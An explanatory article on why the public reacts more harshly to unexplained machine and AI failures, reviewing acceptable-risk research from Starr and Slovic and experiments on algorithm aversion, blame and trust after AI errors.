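# Public aversion to inexplicable machine failures and the acceptable risk of AI

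## What acceptable risk means and when a failure counts as inexplicable

Public aversion to inexplicable machine failures is the tendency of people to judge a machine's mistake more severely, or to ask for more safety from the machine, when nobody can explain the mistake. The issue arises where software takes over human work and sometimes injures people, as in driving, medicine and rail transport. Regulators have to decide how much harm to permit from such systems, knowing that the public reacts to particular failures as well as to statistics. Psychologists have described a related tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people reject or penalize an algorithm more than a person of equal or lower accuracy, especially after seeing it err. A missing explanation might add to that reaction or merely accompany it.

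Suppose a city runs two fleets of buses on the same routes, one driven by people and the other by software, and each fleet seriously injures one pedestrian for every two million miles. After a collision in the first fleet, the driver tells investigators that low sun hid the crossing and that he braked too late. After a collision in the second, the developer's engineers produce a complete log. It shows that the cameras worked and the software registered a pedestrian, but the bus did not slow down. The engineers cannot say why. The driver may be wrong about why he braked late, but his account gives other people something to check and act on, for example by moving the crossing. It also helps pedestrians on other streets guess whether the same thing could happen there.

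### Acceptable risk and the human baseline

Acceptable risk is the level of risk that a public or a regulator is willing to permit in return for a benefit. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated a well-known 1978 survey of attitudes to technological hazards. Their instructions told respondents that the risk would ideally be zero, but that the acceptable level is the one that is "good enough", where further safety is no longer worth restricting or changing the activity. In one of the survey's examples, lower speed limits would make cars safer, but a person can know this and still prefer the present limit.

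A risk target is a stated limit on how often a system may cause a given harm, such as deaths per million miles. Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have long used such targets. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) make much the same distinction between acceptable risk and a risk target. They use "risk tolerance" for the amount of risk a society will withstand and "risk threshold" for the level above which somebody must act. A target can differ from the risk the public will accept. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and then dean of engineering at UCLA, pointed out in a 1970 letter that the owners of an expensive plant may need more safety to protect their investment than the public would insist on. A target can also be looser than the public wants if the people who set it don't consult the public.

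For machines that replace people there is an obvious yardstick, the human baseline: how often people doing the same task cause the same harm. The demanded safety factor is the human baseline divided by the highest machine risk that people say they would accept. If human drivers cause 10 deaths per billion miles and people would accept at most 2 from automated cars, then

10 ÷ 2 = 5, and a factor of 5 means 80% less harm than the baseline.

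In general, a factor of F removes a share of 1 − 1/F of the baseline harm, so a factor of 10 removes 90% and a factor of 100 removes 99%. Large factors therefore differ less in the harm they prevent than their sizes suggest. With the numbers above, going from 5 to 10 prevents one more death per billion miles, and going from 10 to 100 prevents another 0.9.

The factor also depends on which people the baseline includes. If sober, attentive drivers cause half as many deaths per mile as the average driver, a car that is five times safer than the average driver is only two and a half times safer than a sober, attentive one.

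Khlaaf and West, who work at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organization, object to using human performance as the standard for acceptable risk. They note that the older literature on risk did not compare technologies with human error, because no amount of human labour could replace a reactor. Now that developers sell AI as a substitute for labour, some people want average human performance to serve as the acceptable level. Khlaaf and West reply that AI systems fail in distinctly different and unpredictable ways, and that safety analysis concerns the harm a system does while carrying out its purpose, regardless of who carried it out before. They are writing mainly about military uses. Their objection is strong wherever a machine can fail in a way that has no human counterpart. For instance, every vehicle in a fleet could make the same mistake on the same morning, which an average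 of separate human errors cannot capture. The objection is weaker for ordinary road deaths, because the human and machine rates both count deaths, and a family's loss is as great whether a person or a machine was driving.

### Opaque systems, unknown causes and implausible errors

People call a machine's failure inexplicable for at least three different reasons, and they often run them together.

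A system is opaque when nobody can trace its outputs to reasons that a person can follow, even if those outputs are correct. Large neural networks are the usual example, because engineers can print out every number inside one and still be unable to say what the numbers mean. Interpretability, the set of methods for finding out what inside a model produced its output, is meant to reduce this opacity. A single event has an unknown cause when investigators have examined it and cannot say what brought it about. An implausible error is an error on a case that a person would find easy, whether or not anyone knows its technical cause.

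Each can occur without the other two, as some invented cases show.

Suppose a neural network is steering a car when a deer jumps over a wall a few metres ahead, and the car hits it. Nobody could reconstruct how the network makes any of its decisions, but the cause of this collision is clear enough. The car didn't have enough room to stop, and a human driver would have hit the deer too.

Another example is an automatic train that runs on a few hundred written rules, all of which any competent engineer can read. One icy night it overshoots a signal and catches fire, and the fire destroys the recorder. Ice on the rail, a worn brake or a faulty speed sensor would each explain the overshoot, but investigators never find out which it was. Nothing about the control system is opaque, and human drivers also overshoot signals on icy nights.

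In the final example, a car's emergency brake follows a written rule to ignore stationary objects at motorway speed, because an earlier version kept braking for bridges. In clear daylight, the car drives into a parked fire engine that any driver would have seen. The engineers trace the crash to the rule within an hour.

An inexplicable failure here means one whose cause is unknown or cannot be explained in terms that the people affected understand. The train accident fits this definition and the other two do not, although a witness to the fire-engine crash might well call it senseless. Whether a failure is inexplicable can therefore depend on who is asking. Engineers may trace a misread road sign to a particular pattern of pixels that activates a particular group of units in the network. That finding may be correct and repeatable but still not help the injured person understand why they were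 hurt.

The bus in the opening example has an opaque controller and failed for an unknown reason. If the pedestrian stood in plain view, the error was also implausible. The three ideas are easy to confuse because cases like this combine them. Such cases also make public reactions harder to measure, since people who judge the bus harshly may be responding to the missing explanation or to the software's failure at something easy.

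### Starr and the price of choosing a risk

Researchers noticed long before neural networks became a concern that people's tolerance of a hazard depends on more than its death rate. As Fox-Glassman and Weber remark, cars kill and injure far more people each year than nuclear power does, yet nuclear power often feels less safe.

Starr made the first well-known attempt to quantify acceptable risk in a 1969 article in *Science*. Using an approach economists call revealed preference, he tried to infer people's preferences from accident records rather than ask them directly. The approach rested on two assumptions, quoted in *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975): that national accident records show consistent patterns, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to support predictions.

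Starr estimated the risk of death and the dollar benefit per person for a number of activities. He sorted the activities into voluntary ones, which people choose, and involuntary ones, which society imposes on them, and plotted risk against benefit. In both groups, risk seemed to rise with roughly the third power of benefit, so that people put up with about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. The voluntary curve lay about three orders of magnitude above the involuntary one, so Starr concluded that the public will accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. He also suggested that the death rate from disease serves as a psychological yardstick for what other risks people will accept.

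Otway and Cohen repeated the analysis on Starr's own data, and it did not hold up well. Starr's curve for involuntary risk had four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so that point's position on the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen dropped it and fitted lines to the remaining data, involuntary risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit, and voluntary risk with the power of 1.8.

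Because the exponents differ, the famous ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk is not constant. If both kinds of risk rose with the cube of benefit, the benefit would cancel and the ratio would be the same at every level of benefit. With exponents of 1.8 and 6, the ratio falls as the benefit to the power of 4.2, so a tenfold rise in benefit shrinks it by a factor of nearly 16,000. The two fitted lines also cross. Otway and Cohen called any numerical relationship drawn from these data speculative, including their own exponents, which would change a great deal if a single point moved. Points could easily move, because the benefit estimates depended on the method used. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person by estimating how much national output would be lost without it, while Otway and Cohen started from the utilities' sales and got about $100 at most.

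A deeper problem with revealed preference is that accident records show the risks people ran, but not what they believed about those risks at the time or whether they had a choice. People who put up with a danger in 1969 may have done so because they lacked information or an alternative. Starr claimed less than many later readers supposed. In his 1970 letter to the biologist Joshua Lederberg, who had criticized the article in a newspaper column, Starr wrote that he had described past trade-offs without advocating any standard, and he stressed the "approximate and exploratory nature of the analysis".

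The direction of the effect is better supported than its size. Otway and Cohen accepted that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure appear to play an important part in whether people accept a risk. This complicates matters for automated vehicles, because a single risk target covers both passengers, who chose to ride, and pedestrians, who did not choose to be exposed to the risk.

Starr also saw that people do not simply add harms up. Khlaaf and West recount one way of valuing harm that he described, in which one person disabled for a year counts as a greater harm to society than 365 people disabled for a day each, though the number of lost days is the same.

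### Slovic's two factors: dread and unknown risk

The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues instead asked people directly. Their 1978 study, with Baruch Fischhoff as first author, had members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands rate 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles and food colouring to surgery and nuclear power, on nine seven-point scales. The scales covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, how soon death or injury follows, how well those exposed know the risk, how well science knows it, whether skill or diligence can avert harm, how new the risk is, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether it inspires gut-level dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

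Averaging the answers gives a table of 30 hazards by nine scales, and many of the scales overlap heavily. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's repetition of the study, hazards that respondents thought were poorly known to the people who face them also tended to be rated as poorly known to science (a correlation of 0.85), and hazards that they dreaded tended to be ones they expected to be fatal (0.75). Dread and poor knowledge were barely correlated (−0.19). Factor analysis is a statistical method that looks for a small number of underlying dimensions that would produce such a pattern of correlations. Here two dimensions accounted for most of the pattern, so each hazard can be plotted on a map with two coordinates.

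Slovic's 1987 article in *Science* made the map famous. On the first factor, dread risk, the traits that load (that is, go along strongly with the factor) are lack of control, a feeling of dread, catastrophic and fatal consequences, and an unfair division of risks and benefits. On the second, unknown risk, they are harms that people cannot observe, that are new or delayed, and that neither science nor the people who face them understand. A few of the average ratings from the repeated study show how the two can separate:

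| Hazard | Unknown to those who face it | Delayed harm | Dread | Certain to be fatal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food colouring | 5.04 | 5.65 | 2.06 | 2.60 |
| Handguns | 1.78 | 1.80 | 4.36 | 5.53 |
| Motor vehicles | 2.14 | 2.23 | 2.56 | 4.68 |
| Nuclear power | 3.59 | 4.39 | 5.28 | 5.71 |

*Scales run from 1 to 7; a higher number means more of the trait.*

People find handguns frightening and well understood. With food colouring it is the other way round.

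An inexplicable machine failure should score high on the second factor. Neither the people it hurts nor, for now, the experts know its cause; the technology is new; and bystanders cannot see the fault develop inside the software. The immediate harm of a crash is the one trait that does not fit. This placement is an inference, because none of the 30 items was a computer system. It also ignores the difference between knowing a risk and knowing the cause of a particular failure. The scales measure whether people know the risk, but an insurer may know precisely how often a fleet of buses hits someone while nobody knows why a particular bus did.

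Inexplicability could raise dread too. A pedestrian who cannot tell what triggers the failure cannot avoid it by being careful, and lack of control is one of the dread traits. Fox-Glassman and Weber found that dread weighed more heavily in their 2013 data than in 1978, and that involuntary and uncontrollable risks contributed more to it.

The map has held up better than Starr's ratio. Fox-Glassman and Weber found the same two factors 35 years later in a different group of Americans, and the ranking of hazards by perceived risk had barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.83). However, they had only 75 respondents, whom they recruited online. The main criticism is about what can be concluded from the map, because its factors summarize average opinions about whole categories of hazard, and those averages hide a good deal of disagreement.

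In the repeated study, perceived risk did not predict how much safety people wanted. Respondents who found a hazard too risky stated how many "times safer" it would have to be to become acceptable. This measure is a forerunner of the demanded safety factor, but it divides a hazard's present risk by its acceptable risk and involves no human baseline. In 1978 the answers had followed perceived risk closely, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups of respondents. In 2013 the correlations were 0.25 and 0.19, too weak to distinguish from chance. Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all 30 items, yet on average people asked for almost no improvement. Skiing, which they thought less than half as risky, had to become somewhere between 7 and 12 times safer. Some of this is surely noise from a small sample and a tiring questionnaire of about an hour and a half. Even so, a high score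 for unknown risk is a reason to expect unease about a machine, but a regulator cannot work out from it how many times safer the machine would have to be.

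## Whether people judge a machine's error more harshly than a person's

Surveys of perceived risk cover whole classes of hazard, such as nuclear power or skiing, but the reaction to a single mistake is easier to test. An experimenter can describe a mistake, tell half the participants that a person made it and the other half that an algorithm did, and compare the answers. Psychologists have made this comparison many times since 2015, with mixed results, partly because the studies measure different things. Suppose a hospital's software misses a tumour. People who hear about it already had some expectation of the software. They judge how bad the miss was, guess whether it will happen again and whether other hospitals' software has the same weakness, and form a view on who should read the next scan. They may be harsher on the software than they would be on a doctor at one of these steps but not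 at another.

### What people expect before anything goes wrong

A common explanation of algorithm aversion is that people know humans make mistakes but expect machines to be close to perfect, so the same error disappoints them more when a machine makes it. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025) review the evidence for this in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* and find it mixed. Some experiments found that people had higher initial expectations of machines, but others found no difference or that people overestimated the human partner instead.

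Survey evidence from Germany also counts against the idea that people generally believe machines are perfect. Rebitschek, Gigerenzer and Wagner (2021), in *People underestimate the errors made by algorithms for credit scoring*, surveyed a representative sample of 3,086 people. Some respondents estimated, for example, how many of 100 offenders at risk of reoffending a computer program would wrongly pass as safe, and gave the highest number of such mistakes they would find acceptable. Others answered the same questions about human experts. On average, people thought that about one in four of the algorithms' decisions would be wrong, and only a few expected perfect performance. Estimates for human experts were no different overall, though people expected algorithms to overlook slightly fewer suitable job applicants than personnel managers would (4.6 fewer in every 100), and to make one or two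 more errors per 100 than people do when judging whether somebody lives healthily.

Respondents would accept only 5 to 7 algorithmic errors in 100, although they expected 20 to 30. They were about as strict with human experts. Those over 29 would allow a person one or two more errors per 100 than an algorithm, while younger respondents would allow a person about four fewer. On this evidence, the wish for very few errors is not specific to machines. A survey with questions only about how safe a machine should be therefore can't show whether people hold machines to a stricter standard than humans.

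Machines can still disappoint people who don't expect perfection. Rebitschek and colleagues found that 61% of respondents overestimated the measured accuracy of COMPAS, a program used in the American justice system to predict reoffending.

### Watching an algorithm get it wrong

Psychologists have known since the 1950s that statistical formulas often forecast better than experts. Paul Meehl reviewed 20 such comparisons in 1954, and a later meta-analysis of 136 studies on human health and behaviour found that algorithms outperformed human forecasters by 10% on average. Experts and laypeople still often preferred human forecasts, and most earlier explanations for this rested on anecdote. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, suspected that people turn against algorithms after seeing them err. They observed that a driver who picks a slow route to work will usually excuse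 the mistake, but may stop trusting a satnav that makes the same one.

In their first study, 361 people at a Wharton School laboratory played the part of an admissions officer. They used data on real former MBA students, such as test scores and essay quality, to forecast each student's performance as a percentile of the class. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same kind of data. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw how far off each one was. Another group saw 15 of the model's forecasts next to the true results. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether to use their own forecasts or the model's for ten paid rounds, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

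The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five studies, so people who bet against it could expect to earn less. Yet people who had seen it perform were less confident in it, and less likely to choose it, than people who had not. This held even among those who had just watched it beat the human. Participants also lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

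The other four studies varied the set-up. A second laboratory study, with 206 people, looked more closely at the condition in which participants saw both sets of forecasts. Two online studies, with 410 and 1,036 people, replaced the students with US states, which participants ranked by their number of departing airline passengers. In the last study, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, rather than between the model's and their own.

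These experiments are strong evidence because participants had money at stake and their choice had a correct answer. They also show that people did not reject all algorithms, since those who had not seen the model perform were more willing to bet on it. But the model was a simple formula, and its errors were harmless forecasts that missed by some percentiles. In four of the five studies, the alternative was the participant's own judgement, which people may prefer for reasons unrelated to machines. The study that used a stranger's forecasts is therefore the closest to the position of a passenger or a patient, who compares a machine with somebody else.

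### The same mistake under two names

Dietvorst and colleagues measured confidence and choice, not how bad people thought an error was. Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025) asked people directly about the severity of errors in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*. They also tested whether people might judge algorithms more harshly because they are harder on any new method. In most comparisons, a person is the established way of doing the job and the algorithm is the new one.

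In their first study, the researchers told 594 Americans about a state commission that was reviewing college admissions. In a pile of 100 applications, the commission had included 30 from students who later failed to graduate, and it asked either a human officer or an algorithm to identify them. The officer or algorithm missed 16. The researchers also varied whether the officer or the algorithm was the conventional method, which they described as the one that the college had used for ten years, that 85% of the field used, and that the system depended on. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how serious the mistake was and how much continued use of the method concerned them, and the researchers averaged the two ratings.

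When people conventionally made the decision, participants rated the algorithm's mistake 5.01 and the officer's identical mistake 4.23. This difference of 0.78 is about 0.7 standard deviations, which is large for an experiment that changes only a label. When algorithms conventionally made the decision, the ratings were 4.91 for the algorithm and 4.60 for the officer, a smaller difference of 0.31.

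A second study, with 605 participants, described a factory where an analyst or an algorithm inspected loudspeakers and missed 12 of 30 defective ones. The pattern was the same. When people usually did this job, the algorithm's mistake scored 5.36 and the person's 4.68. When algorithms usually did it, the scores were 5.16 and 4.93.

In the admissions study, making algorithms the convention raised the rating of the officer's mistake by 0.37 and lowered the rating of the algorithm's by only 0.10, so the gap narrowed mostly because participants judged the person more harshly. In the speaker study, the two changes were closer in size (0.25 and 0.20). These figures give regulators only modest reason to hope that people will mind machine errors less once the machines are familiar.

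Tariq and colleagues also did not preregister the studies, the cases were hypothetical, and the error rates of 40% and 53% were far above what a transport or medical regulator would license. They described the conventional method as long established, widely used and depended on, so the results can't show which of these mattered. Still, the experiments show that a good part of the penalty depends on which method is conventional, and that some of it remains even when the machine is the conventional method.

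### From one error to the next

People also use an error to predict what will happen later and elsewhere. In four experiments in different settings, *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that people generalize more broadly from an AI system's error to other AI systems than from a comparable human error to other people. This seems to be because people believe AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its errors. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) describes how earlier researchers found the same asymmetry and called it "algorithmic transference", and suggests that people find it hard to tell one AI apart from AIs in general.

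Some of this harsher judgment is reasonable. If a bus driver fails to brake for a pedestrian, we learn a lot about him, a little about his employer's training, and almost nothing about drivers in another city. If a software-driven bus fails to brake, every bus running the same version may have the same fault, so it is reasonable for a passenger to avoid the whole fleet after one collision.

The inference is weaker when it extends to a rival company's buses, which may run entirely different software. It still has some value, because two developers may buy the same sensors or train their systems on similar data. An experiment that told participants whether the two systems shared any components would help separate reasonable caution from prejudice. Until somebody runs one, the broader generalization that Dai and colleagues found does not by itself prove a bias. It does mean that a careful developer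 can lose customers over an accident caused by a rival's carelessness.

The belief that machines cannot learn was true of the formula in the admissions experiments, which did not improve as the participants watched. It is often false of a commercial self-driving fleet, because engineers who find a fault can correct it in every vehicle at once, whereas human drivers have to learn the lesson individually. But such a correction is hard to make if nobody can find out what went wrong, and pessimism about future errors is then better founded. It would therefore be reasonable for people to ask whether the cause has been identified before deciding how much an accident should worry them.

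### Who gets the job afterwards

A person can consider an algorithm's mistake very serious and still want to keep using the algorithm. Tariq and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 6, how much they favoured keeping the method that had erred, and to say whether they would recommend people or algorithms in future.

| Study | Convention | Who erred | Willingness to keep (1–6) | Share recommending the one that erred |
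|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admissions | People | Person | 3.62 | 55% |
| Admissions | People | Algorithm | 1.86 | 11% |
| Admissions | Algorithms | Person | 2.48 | 18% |
| Admissions | Algorithms | Algorithm | 3.03 | 19% |
| Speakers | People | Person | 3.54 | 48% |
| Speakers | People | Algorithm | 1.59 | 6% |
| Speakers | Algorithms | Person | 1.88 | 7% |
| Speakers | Algorithms | Algorithm | 2.77 | 31% |

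When people conventionally did the job, participants were about five times as likely to stand by an admissions officer who made an error as by an algorithm that did. In the speaker factory study, they were eight times as likely to stand by a person as by an algorithm. When algorithms conventionally did the job, the preference for people disappeared in the admissions study and reversed in the factory study. Convention affected what participants would do about an error far more than how serious they thought it was.

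Tariq and colleagues conclude that the new convention offset algorithm aversion in these choices, but the percentages can also be read less favorably. Participants heard test results for only one method, and in most rows of the table, most of them rejected the method they had seen fail and chose the untested one. Established human workers were the main exception, since about half the participants kept them. When algorithms became the convention, the share recommending the admissions officer after a mistake fell from 55% to 18%, while the share recommending the algorithm after a mistake rose only from 11% to 19%. The algorithm gained more in the factory, but even there fewer than a third of participants recommended it after its mistake. Preferring the conventional method also isn't necessarily a bias, because the researchers had told participants that the system depended on it, and replacing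 something a system depends on is expensive.

Higher stakes might make people more reluctant to leave a job to a machine. *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 150 German students. An earlier study by some of the same researchers had found more aversion in grave cases, such as driving and medical scans, than in mild ones, such as weather forecasts and dating, but those tasks also differ in many other ways. In the new experiment, every student faced the same business decision and chose between a consultant who succeeds in 60% of cases and a program that succeeds in 70%. Half the students read that the decision hardly mattered to the company, and half read that a failure could threaten its existence.

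Thirteen of 75 students (17%) chose the consultant when little was at stake, and 23 of 75 (31%) did when a great deal was. The p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, and the data are compatible with anything from no effect to a difference of about 27 percentage points. Filiz and colleagues point to a clearer result among the 99 business students, where the share rose from 12% to 36%. But subtracting these students from the total shows that the share fell among the 51 from other faculties, from 7 of 23 to 6 of 28. Given this inconsistency, the effect needs a larger study. The students also earned one euro for a success whatever was at stake for the imaginary company, and none of them saw the program fail. The experiment therefore offers tentative evidence about whether people choose a machine for an important job, but little evidence about how they react after it errs.

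The same caution applies to the largest body of evidence on people's preferences. *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* is a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of earlier results, that covers 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. According to MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025), it argues that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than humans at the task and that the task does not call for attention to their individual circumstances. Otherwise, they prefer a person. That would explain why many people accept AI forecasts of share prices but want a human doctor to diagnose a skin cancer, even when the software is more accurate.

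In a robustness check reported in the meta-analysis's supplement, the researchers sorted decisions into four groups by splitting both beliefs at the median. Where people rated AI as capable and personal attention as unnecessary, they preferred AI by an average of 0.20 standard deviations. In the other three groups, the average preference was against AI, by 0.36 to 0.70 standard deviations. Results also varied widely within each group. Even in the group most favourable to AI, 80% of new studies would be expected to fall between −0.26 and 0.66, so a single study could easily find a preference for people.

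A few of the pooled experiments, including those of Dietvorst and colleagues, show participants an error, but the meta-analysis measures preference between AI and people rather than the response to a mistake. Seeing a mistake probably affects that preference by changing how capable people believe the AI is. Most passengers don't need a driver who understands them as individuals, so on this theory they should accept an automated car as long as they believe it drives better than a person. A well-publicized crash would weaken that belief and could lead them to refuse the car even if its overall record remained better than a human driver's.

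### Where the penalty disappears or turns round

Some experiments have found that people judge a machine's error no more harshly than a person's. In a study by Kox and colleagues, participants followed a virtual partner, either a human or a robot, through a simulated military mission. When the partner led them into a hazard and then explained that it had failed to detect the threat, participants judged the human and the robot alike. The explanation may have helped to make the judgments similar, since neither the officer nor the algorithm in the admissions study offered one.

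By contrast, Qin, Zhou and Zhong, in *Why human mistakes hurt more?*, asked 250 people about errors by human and AI agents and found that the human errors provoked stronger negative emotions, whether the error was minor or severe. This contradicts Tariq and colleagues less directly than it may seem to, because a person can be angrier with a careless clerk than with a computer and still find the computer's mistake more worrying.

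Intentions seem to affect how harshly people judge an error. Bigman and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination*, ran eight studies on hiring decisions that disadvantaged women. Participants felt less outrage when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had, and were less inclined to hold the company responsible, because they did not think an algorithm could be prejudiced. Kox and colleagues cite experiments by Hidalgo and colleagues which found, more generally, that people judge humans mostly by their intentions and machines mostly by their results. They also cite a study in which people judged a robot more harshly than a person for incompetence, but a person more harshly than a robot for selfish or dishonest conduct.

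This distinction makes sense of two conflicting findings about how responsible people hold an organization. Bigman and colleagues found that the public is more lenient with an organization when an algorithm, rather than a person, discriminates. But in experiments by Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), summarized by Cambridge Judge Business School, people held a hospital more responsible for an injury, and were more likely to take legal action, when AI had played a part than when only a human doctor had. Much of what offends people about discrimination is the attitude behind it, and software has no attitude to resent. An injury during treatment is normally a failure of competence, and nobody supposes that the doctor meant it. Crashes are like medical injuries in this respect, so the research on outrage is a poor guide to how the public will react to them.

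The hospital experiments also varied how the doctor and the AI worked together. Reactions were milder when the doctor made an independent assessment and actively combined it with the AI's output than when the doctor played a smaller part. *The AI Double Standard* mentions research in which participants consistently blamed a self-driving car more than a human driver, and more so after severe accidents. Human involvement can change how people judge a car as well. *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020) studied scenarios in which a car controlled jointly by a person and a machine hits and kills a pedestrian. When only one of the two had made an error, participants blamed that one more. When both had erred, they blamed the machine less than the person.

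Awad and colleagues worried that the public would therefore react too little to faults in partly automated cars, and that juries could not be relied on to keep such cars safe. This is the opposite of the usual concern about algorithm aversion, but the two are compatible. People looking for someone at the scene to blame have only the machine when it works alone, whereas a human supervisor gives them a person who could have known better, even if the supervisor's job was to watch for rare failures that are easy to miss.

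Supervisors do miss AI errors. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek schoolteachers a pupil's exercise with a proposed score of 5 out of 10, attributed either to a human colleague or to an AI grader. The teachers could see which answers were right and which were wrong, so they could work out the fair score, which was 8 for some exercises and 2 for others. They then entered their own score.

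The teachers corrected an overly harsh proposed score less when it was labelled as the AI's than when it was labelled as a colleague's. Their own marks missed the fair score by about 1.6 points with the AI label and about 1.4 with the colleague label. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, the gap was 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed score was too generous, the label made no clear difference. The effect on harsh scores was concentrated among teachers who were younger, held higher degrees or felt confident with technology, although the estimates for these subgroups overlap with those for other teachers.

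Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the teachers' view of the AI as able and responsible. That explanation fits poorly with their own data, in which teachers rated human graders as more able than AI graders whether the score was harsh or generous. The teachers also gave these opinions after grading, so the opinions may be a result of the grading rather than a cause of it. The behaviour is better established than the reason for it. A teacher who leaves the 5 in place may not see it as an error, so the behaviour isn't evidence that people forgive machines. People can penalise an error only after they notice it, and the AI label seems to make them less likely to notice when the machine is strict. This is a problem for the hospitals too. Patients are reassured when a professional works closely with the AI, but the professional may not catch its mistakes.

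The software-driven bus that failed to brake for a pedestrian is a strong candidate for a large penalty under these conditions, because human drivers are still the convention in most cities, the harm is physical, the failure is one of competence, and nobody on board shares the blame. If a safety driver had been at the wheel and had also failed to react, the findings of Awad and colleagues suggest that much of the blame would have moved to that driver. If automated buses had carried most of the city's passengers for ten years, people would probably still rate the collision as somewhat more serious than one caused by a human driver, but they would be more willing to keep the buses running. If the buses were instead accused of skipping stops in poorer districts, the public might well be less outraged than if human drivers had chosen to skip them.

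## Whether inexplicability itself makes the judgement harsher

People may judge an algorithm's mistake more harshly than a person's because the method is new or because they believe software cannot learn, rather than because the mistake is inexplicable. In those cases, a full explanation might not change their minds. To isolate the effect of inexplicability, an experimenter has to show every group a machine's failure and vary only how well people can make sense of it.

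Some researchers measure the effect of an implausible error by having the machine fail either on a case that almost anyone would get right or on one that people would also find hard. Others keep the error the same and vary whether the machine gives a reason for its decision, which measures something closer to the effect of opacity.

### Why failing at something easy looks like incompetence

A teacher learns little when a pupil gets a difficult integral wrong, because good pupils do too. But if the pupil can't add two fractions, the teacher will probably doubt the rest of the homework. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people reason about machines in the same way, and call this human projection. People assume that a machine has a single level of ability across a whole field, and that whatever is hard for a person is hard for the machine.

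Some invented numbers show why an easy failure then counts for so much. Suppose half of all tutoring programs are good and half are bad. On an easy problem, a good program fails 2% of the time and a bad one 20%. On a hard problem, the rates are 60% and 90%. Someone who sees a program fail an easy problem should put the chance that it is a bad one at

20 ÷ (20 + 2) ≈ 91%.

After a failure on a hard problem, the chance is only 90 ÷ (90 + 60) = 60%.

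This reasoning works as long as the machine finds easy what people find easy. Dreyfuss and Raux write the difficulty that a person attributes to a machine's task as

perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for the machine,

where λ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the degree of projection. At λ = 0 the person knows what the machine finds hard, and at λ = 1 the person goes entirely by human standards. If a machine fails one problem in five however hard people find it, a failure on an easy problem is no more informative than a failure on a hard one. Somebody with a high λ will then condemn the machine too quickly.

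*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) provides some separate support for the assumption of a single ability. In an experiment it describes, people expected an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. A passenger who reads that an automated car drove into a parked fire engine may therefore also doubt that it can merge or give way, though these tasks may depend on different parts of the software.

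Research on automation found a similar pattern long before chatbots. Müller (2025), in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, cites a 2006 study by Madhavan and colleagues in which people searched for targets with an automated aid. People trusted the aid less when it made mistakes on targets that were easy to see than when it erred only on difficult ones. They also disagreed with it more often on the difficult targets, where they most needed help, and performed worse overall. Madhavan and colleagues suggested telling operators about an aid's specific limitations so that they could compare its accuracy with their own.

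### Maths problems and car seats

To test projection in the laboratory, Dreyfuss and Raux needed a machine whose failures were unrelated to how hard people found a problem. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT 3.5, a 2023 model, answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person, and it failed about a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard. Participants still expected it to do worse on the problems that were harder for people, putting its chance of success at about 90% on the easiest and 65% on the hardest.

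The researchers then asked each participant how likely the model was to solve a particular hard problem, showed them its answer to a different problem, and asked again. Participants earned more money for more accurate predictions. Among those who saw the model fail, confidence dropped further when the failed problem was easier, by 0.076 percentage points for each point of difficulty. A failure on a problem that 9% of people get wrong therefore lowered confidence by about 5 points more than a failure on one that 77% get wrong.

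That effect is statistically significant but small. The same test with human problem-solvers gave 0.159, about twice as much, so the effect is not specific to machines. Only 114 people saw a human fail, so the estimates are too imprecise to show that people are more lenient towards the machine. But they don't suggest that an easy failure counts against a machine more than against a human.

The field experiment found larger effects. It used Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org that matches each question to a library of answers checked by people. When Dewey goes wrong, it usually gives a sound answer to a question the parent did not ask. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, one useless reply explains where to install the seat, and another discusses the best brand of baby food. Dreyfuss and Raux looked through real conversations for pairs like this,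 in which two users had asked the same thing and received equally useless answers. A panel of parents rated how useful each answer was. Parents also estimated the chance that a reasonable human would have misunderstood the question in the same way.

The researchers then showed 905 parents and expectant parents three useful chatbot answers followed by two failures. About half saw two of the more reasonable failures, and the rest saw two of the less reasonable ones. Belief in the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% more after the unreasonable failures than after the reasonable ones, and trust fell 75% more. At the end, participants could choose a link to the chatbot or to a collection of parenting articles. After reasonable failures, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% after unreasonable ones. Within three weeks, 3.3% and 1.3% respectively had used it, but that is only about 15 people and 6 people,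 so the choice of link is the more reliable result.

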